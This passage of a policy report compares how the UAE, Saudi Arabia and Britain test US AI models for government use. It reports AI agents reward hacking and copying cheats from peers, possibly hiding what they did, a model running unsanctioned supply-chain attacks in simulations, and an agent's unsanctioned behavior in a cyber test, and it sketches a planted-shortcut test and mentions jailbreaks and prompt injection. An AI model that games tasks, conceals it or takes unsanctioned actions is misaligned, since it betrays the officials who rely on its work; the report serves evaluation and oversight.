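| 2% | 2,009 | 2,508 |
| 20% | 6,590 | 2,580 |

Model A is better in the first row and much worse in the second. The two perform equally well overall when about 4% of cases offer a shortcut. Even then, a buyer might still prefer B, because a model that cheats may also hide what it has done, and officials can find an honest mistake more easily.

A model that cheats more can still be better at the work. On a legal benchmark in SpaceXAI's launch announcement, Grok 4.7 scored 19.6%, against 2.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. SpaceXAI chose which results to present, and all three models failed most of the tasks. But a Saudi legal department that compared the models only on cheating would miss a difference that affects its daily work.

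The cheating rate also depends on whether agents can see others cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, using about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Labeling the cheat as rejected didn't stop most agents from copying it. If agencies use HUMAIN ONE to run teams of agents with shared records, a cheating rate measured on agents working alone could be far too low.

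Cisco found that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode lowered the success rate of attacks spread over several messages by about 45 percentage points. An agency that turned reasoning off to save money could lose that protection without knowing it.

### What a buyer can learn without its own testing body

An official in Riyadh can use public results to decide what to ask before signing. Grok's 50.9% result is a good reason to ask SpaceXAI which of the 11 environments caused problems and what the company has changed since. The cheating matters less to a ministry that wants help with letters if most of it happened in programming tasks, which the official can check in Gray Swan's data before the meeting. The official can then ask HUMAIN which Grok version and settings the service will use.

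Rankings from several testers are more useful than one score because Gray Swan's cheating test, FAR.AI's estimates and SpaceXAI's figures on refusals measure different things. Grok 4.7 could reliably refuse dangerous requests and still cheat on office work. A ministry that gives agents access to its files should care most about cheating and hidden instructions, while one that offers a chatbot to the public should look first at the strength of the safeguards.

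The buyer can't simply rerun Gray Swan's test, because the company keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. But the buyer can borrow a method from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), which points out that people and AI judges are both unreliable at spotting cheating. The paper plants shortcuts in the tasks whose use a program can detect automatically. It also tests whether different warnings in the instructions prevent cheating, including kinds of cheating that the warning doesn't mention.

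A ministry could run a similar test in a copy of its permit system. It might add a button that marks an application as checked without opening the documents, give the agent 100 old applications and a tight deadline, and log every use of the button. If the agent never used it, the rule of three would give an estimated upper limit of about 3% on the true rate for that shortcut. If the agent used it 40 times, neither HUMAIN nor SpaceXAI could dismiss the result as an American laboratory's artificial test.

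Two or three programmers and an official who knows the work could run this in a few weeks, without access to Grok's weights. They should run it again whenever SpaceXAI replaces the model, so the contract would have to require HUMAIN to announce replacements in advance. They still couldn't measure how much Grok would help someone build a weapon. The kingdom depends on SpaceXAI and CAISI to measure that, and on whatever results either chooses to share.

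## What Gulf authorities check for themselves, compared with the UK

The UAE opened a national laboratory for testing AI systems in May 2026, and G42 has promised to check whether its own models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Neither the laboratory nor G42 appears to have published results for a US model that a Gulf government uses. Saudi Arabia has a national method for assessing AI risks, but public summaries don't mention a required test of how a model behaves. By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute has tested several leading US models before release.

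### G42's safety framework

G42 (2025) published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025, nine months after it and other AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul. The nonprofits SaferAI and METR helped write it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) then compared twelve such policies on nine features, including danger thresholds and conditions for halting a release. G42's was one of five with all nine, along with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. METR was not a neutral judge of a framework it had helped write, but it quotes the policies at length, so readers can check the comparison.

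G42's framework sets two thresholds, one for biological weapons and one for cyberattacks. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon, or could help design new weapons that do much more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage. G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible later additions.

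G42 starts with public and in-house benchmarks. If its model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside model known to be below the threshold for a dangerous ability, G42 presumes its own model is below that threshold too. If these first tests can't rule out the ability, G42 runs deeper tests, using fine-tuning and tools to get past refusals. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger protections, and if G42 can't provide them, it has to restrict the model's release or pause its development.

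The shortcut saves a lot of work. Suppose G42 trains an Arabic model that answers 40% of a set of virology questions correctly, and a foreign model that experts have judged safe answers 60%. G42 can stop testing there. But if those experts missed something in the foreign model, G42 will miss it too. So G42 sometimes depends on foreign tests even for models it trains itself.

The language rule is also weak. G42 writes that models made for a language such as Arabic or Hindi "may be tested in those languages". That testing should be compulsory, given what Hawkins and colleagues found about refusals in Portuguese.

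### Does the framework cover OpenAI's models?

G42's framework probably doesn't cover a released OpenAI model that Inception42 supplies to a ministry, because G42 promises to evaluate "our models" and refers to "a given G42 model". The framework would presumably cover a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss that G42 had tuned and offered as its own. A closed model that OpenAI tuned at G42's request could fall under either company's policy.

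G42 has a separate procedure for AI that it buys. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a checklist of more than forty questions for suppliers, on subjects such as training data, privacy and bias testing. A review committee has to approve the purchase, and G42 doesn't go ahead if it lacks enough information about the risks. OpenAI could answer much of the checklist from its published safety records, without any new testing.

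An application that Inception42 builds around an OpenAI model should get closer scrutiny, because it is G42's own system. G42 requires red-teaming and checks of how well the system performs for different groups of people before it goes live. Independent teams are also supposed to test the model in high-risk and frontier cases. If Inception42 followed these rules for Abu Dhabi's food-import pilot, someone tested the system. G42 files its risk assessments in a repository for its own responsible-AI team, which would explain why the public hasn't seen one.

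G42 also promised yearly external audits of its governance, but in October 2025 it still described them in the future tense. A governance audit checks whether the right committee reviewed a model and kept records, and it doesn't require the auditor to rerun any tests.

G42's American suppliers aren't clearly better on independent oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies and found such oversight largely absent. G42 scored 25% for mentioning a role similar to a chief risk officer, against a median of zero. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

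### The UAE's laboratory and buying rules

The UAE's Cyber Security Council set up the National AI Test and Validation Lab with Cisco and a local software company, Open Innovation AI (2026). The lab looks for jailbreaks, data leaks, tampered weights and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. It also examines what an AI agent might do with its tools. Systems that pass receive a national certification mark.

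Federal and local government bodies can use the lab, so Abu Dhabi's food authority could submit its import checker. The council's head, Mohamed Al-Kuwaiti, said the lab would help ensure that "every AI model and every AI agent" deployed in the economy is secure. But the launch announcement doesn't require anyone to submit a system, and it doesn't name any model the lab has tested.

The partners expect to analyze tens of thousands of agents a year. At 20,000 a year, that is 80 a day over 250 working days, so software will have to do nearly all of the analysis. Software is good at running thousands of known attacks against a chatbot, but it can't detect that a system has misread the production date on a box of chicken unless someone who knows the correct date has included that case in the test.

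Cisco is also a partner in Stargate UAE. It doesn't train the models, so the conflict of interest is mild, but the lab should publish its methods and failure rate if it wants to reassure skeptics. The announcement doesn't mention any special access from developers, so the lab probably can't run full tests for dangerous capabilities on OpenAI's closed models.

*The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, from the UAE Cyber Security Council, comes closest to a general testing duty. It sets minimum security requirements for adopting AI, and its official summary calls for human oversight of critical decisions and "comprehensive testing and validation" to keep systems running reliably. An agency could probably comply by testing for attacks and breakdowns, without checking whether the answers are right or politically balanced.

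Other UAE rules require less. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *UAE AI Justice Atlas* lists the country's AI charter, its ethics principles and its guideline on AI in government services as non-binding. The UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance Holds Workshop on Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Procurements* (2024) describes selection criteria and a step-by-step manual for federal buyers but does not mention testing a model. Dubai certifies companies that sell AI, and IBM and the telecoms group e& were among the first to reach the top tier, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai AI Seal Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI*. Because the certificate covers the company, it is little help to an official who wants to know whether a particular assistant works.

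The best rule is the UAE central bank's guidance for banks, which calls for bias tests every year or whenever a model changes materially, according to Modulos, which sells compliance software. The guidance uses "should" throughout, but the central bank expects financial firms to follow it. A similar rule for ministries would have required a new bias test if the Abu Dhabi food pilot moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6.

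### The Saudi rules

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) leads the kingdom's AI strategy and issues most of its AI guidance. Its newest document, the National AI Risk Management Framework, covers government and private bodies. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia launches national AI risk framework* describes four phases: defining the system's scope, assessing its risks, treating them, and monitoring the result. Assessors place each risk in a matrix by its likelihood and potential harm. They can then restrict the system, add controls, shift the risk through a contract or insurance, or accept it.

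The summary doesn't mention a test of model behavior, but the matrix is hard to fill in honestly without one. An official assessing a Grok-based permit assistant has to estimate how often it would wrongly turn down a worker. An error rate of one case in 20 belongs in a very different place in the matrix from one in 5,000, and the official can't learn which is closer to the truth from SpaceXAI's brochure. The International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT*, a US government note on the draft, told American exporters to expect compliance requirements for developers and deployers. A ministry could cite that when demanding test results from HUMAIN.

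SDAIA's older guidance is weaker. Latham & Watkins' *Lexology In Depth Artificial Intelligence Law Saudi Arabia* calls its ethics principles "not legally binding" and reports no known enforcement powers specific to them. Morrison Foerster notes that the principles describe SDAIA as the enforcement authority. Both firms may be right, since the principles can name SDAIA as the enforcer without creating binding obligations for it to enforce. SDAIA also published guidelines on generative AI for government entities in January 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Published SDAIA Generative Artificial Intelligence Guidelines for Optimal Adoption in Government Entities* says they cover government data, critical decisions and the role of each agency's data office.

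According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, other Saudi authorities separately regulate government data, cybersecurity, and cloud services and data centers. The personal data law applies to residents' information even when it is processed abroad. If an agency sent a worker's file to a Grok server in the United States, the law would protect the worker's data, but it doesn't require Grok's answer to be correct.

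The table shows what public descriptions of these rules require. An individual ministry may have written stricter tests into its own contracts.

| Rule or scheme | Applies to | Test of model behavior |
|---|---|---|
| UAE AI security policy | Organizations adopting AI | Security and reliability only |
| UAE test laboratory | Bodies that submit a system | Attacks and agent risks; no published duty to submit |
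| UAE ethics principles, charter and adoption guideline | Developers and public services | No binding requirement |
| UAE federal buying guidelines | Ministries | None mentioned |
| Dubai AI Seal | AI companies | None mentioned |
| UAE central bank guidance | Financial firms | Bias, yearly or after a material change |
| Saudi risk framework | Government and private bodies | Monitoring required; no test mentioned |
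| Saudi ethics principles | Anyone building or using AI | No binding requirement |
| Saudi generative AI guidelines | Government entities | None mentioned |
| Saudi data, security and cloud rules | Data holders and operators | None mentioned |

### How Britain got to test American models

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The UAE and Saudi Arabia attended and signed the summit's declaration on AI risks, but neither built a comparable testing body afterward.

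The UK staffed its AI Security Institute with people whom the developers would take seriously. Its more than 100 technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute receives £66 million a year and has priority use of national computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

In late 2024 the institute and the body that is now CAISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Britain's testers also attacked the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its launch. Eastern Eye reports that the institute also tests Meta's models before wider deployment. According to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the first two years of testing covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and influence on people.

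In the best-documented fix, Anthropic restructured its safeguards after the joint British and American tests. Its own staff had built and tested those safeguards but missed the weakness.

A more recent British result is relevant to ADNOC, which plans to run OpenAI agents. On September 28, 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software or a supplier that the real target relies on. ADNOC may not use GPT-6 Astra, and simulations differ from a real oil company's operations, but the institute's free report lets ADNOC's engineers know to look for this behavior.

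Testing can itself be dangerous. The institute has published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behavior during a routine cyber test. On October 1 it described changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remains. A new laboratory in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would also need to secure its tests before giving a capable model hacking tools.

Britain's access depends on the developers' goodwill, as Anthropic's reported refusal over Mythos 5.1 showed. The institute can publish a critical report, but it can't stop a release. Like a contracted testing firm, it also has some reason to be tactful about the developers.

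### Access, staff, money and bargaining power

| | UK | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Unreleased models, some without safeguards | No special access announced | No special access announced |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Lab's number unpublished | No comparable body announced |
| Money | £66 million a year | Lab's budget unpublished | No comparable budget announced |
| Bargaining power | Skilled testing; close work with CAISI | Contracts, data center sites, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic | Contracts, planned sites, HUMAIN's stake in SpaceX |

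Both Gulf states could afford an institute like Britain's. At $1.30 to the pound, the $3 billion that HUMAIN put into xAI would pay for Britain's institute for about 35 years. They would also have enough computing power, since the US government has approved tens of thousands of advanced chips for G42 and HUMAIN.

People who can test models are harder to find. G42 has started training Emiratis in subjects such as red-teaming and data annotation through QudraTech, a program in Abu Dhabi and Al Ain. The program had 130 annotators in October 2025, and 94% of participants had no earlier experience of AI. The trainees can't replace former OpenAI researchers at measuring biological risk, but they are much better placed than most people in London to notice when a chatbot misunderstands a question in Emirati Arabic.

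The two Gulf states have a different kind of bargaining power from Britain's. OpenAI wants Abu Dhabi's money, electricity and contracts, so the emirate could make testing rights a condition of its next agreement. There is no public evidence that it has asked for them, and the state funds that own shares in the developers might not want it to.

### The case for relying on foreign tests

A small country that copies a difficult test badly, because it lacks experts or computing power, may be worse off than one that doesn't try. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A Gulf lab on a small budget could therefore reassure its ministers with an estimate of that ability that is too low. Britain's record supports this argument, because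 its institute needed a large staff, years of practice and rare access to reach its current level of skill.

A second argument is that more testers would only repeat the work. Critics said this about Britain's institute when it opened, as Eastern Eye recalls, and the fix at Anthropic suggests they were too pessimistic. But each extra tester does add less than the one before. Suppose every tester finds 60% of a model's serious flaws, independently of the others. (The figure is invented.) The share that at least one of n testers finds is then

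1 − 0.4ⁿ

If each tester independently finds 60% of a model's flaws, the developer and CAISI together find 84%, and adding Britain's institute raises the share to about 94%. A Gulf lab testing fourth would raise it to about 97%. The gain would probably be even smaller in practice, because testers who use similar methods miss similar flaws.

The same formula strongly supports local testing of local systems. If nobody else has tested an assistant that answers questions about Emirati labor law, a Gulf lab would find 60% of its flaws, instead of adding 4 percentage points to the share others have already found.

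Finally, developers want to avoid disasters for their own sake, which can make them test carefully but doesn't oblige them to show anyone the results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes risk assessments that draw on model tests, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. No Gulf government could see as much of a model's worldwide use as its developer can. In Britain, developers gave the institute unreleased models without being legally required to, but Anthropic reportedly held one back.

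### The case against it

Foreign testers don't look for some of the failures that matter most in a Gulf ministry, such as a wrong answer about a worker's right to change jobs. Copying Britain's approach wouldn't fix this, because the British institute concentrates on severe risks that cross borders. A British benefits office that buys an AI assistant also has to check for itself whether the assistant gets the benefit rules right.

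Language is an even better reason for local tests, because a tuned model that reliably refuses harmful requests in English may not do so in Emirati Arabic. British test results don't help much here, since testers in London presumably work mostly in English.

G42 already has some tools for testing models. Its AraGen leaderboard grades models' Arabic answers on correctness, completeness, conciseness, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Its health company, M42, built tests for clinical models. G42 also founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation with Microsoft and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. G42 says the foundation is independent of its founders. If so, it would be a reasonable candidate to retest a model that Inception42 supplies.

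The third objection, about interests, is that a government that relies entirely on American testers has to take a decision like the withdrawal of Fable 5 on trust. Britain could compare the US government's claims with the results of its own tests, though that gave it no control over the model.

Local testers also have interests of their own. The UAE's lab checks systems for compliance with national AI policy, and a government could use a certification mark to reward chatbots that follow its political line. Residents would be better protected if the lab published its questions on sensitive subjects and let a university repeat the tests. An outside body such as Britain's institute might be more willing to report that a model leaves out criticism of the state, but it has little reason to pay for such tests.

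Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could do all of this without building an institute on the scale of Britain's. A team of 20 people could test which requests models refuse in Gulf Arabic, check answers against local law and repeat the work after every model change. It could keep its costs down with optstop, a free tool from the British institute that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough.

Such a team might gain the access that Gulf governments lack. Britain's testers are useful to developers because they find flaws that the companies want to fix. Few people at OpenAI or SpaceXAI can write a convincing jailbreak in Emirati Arabic or in Najdi, the dialect of central Saudi Arabia. A Gulf lab that sent those companies 50 working jailbreaks, with the failed requests and the model's answers, would have a good argument for seeing the next model early.
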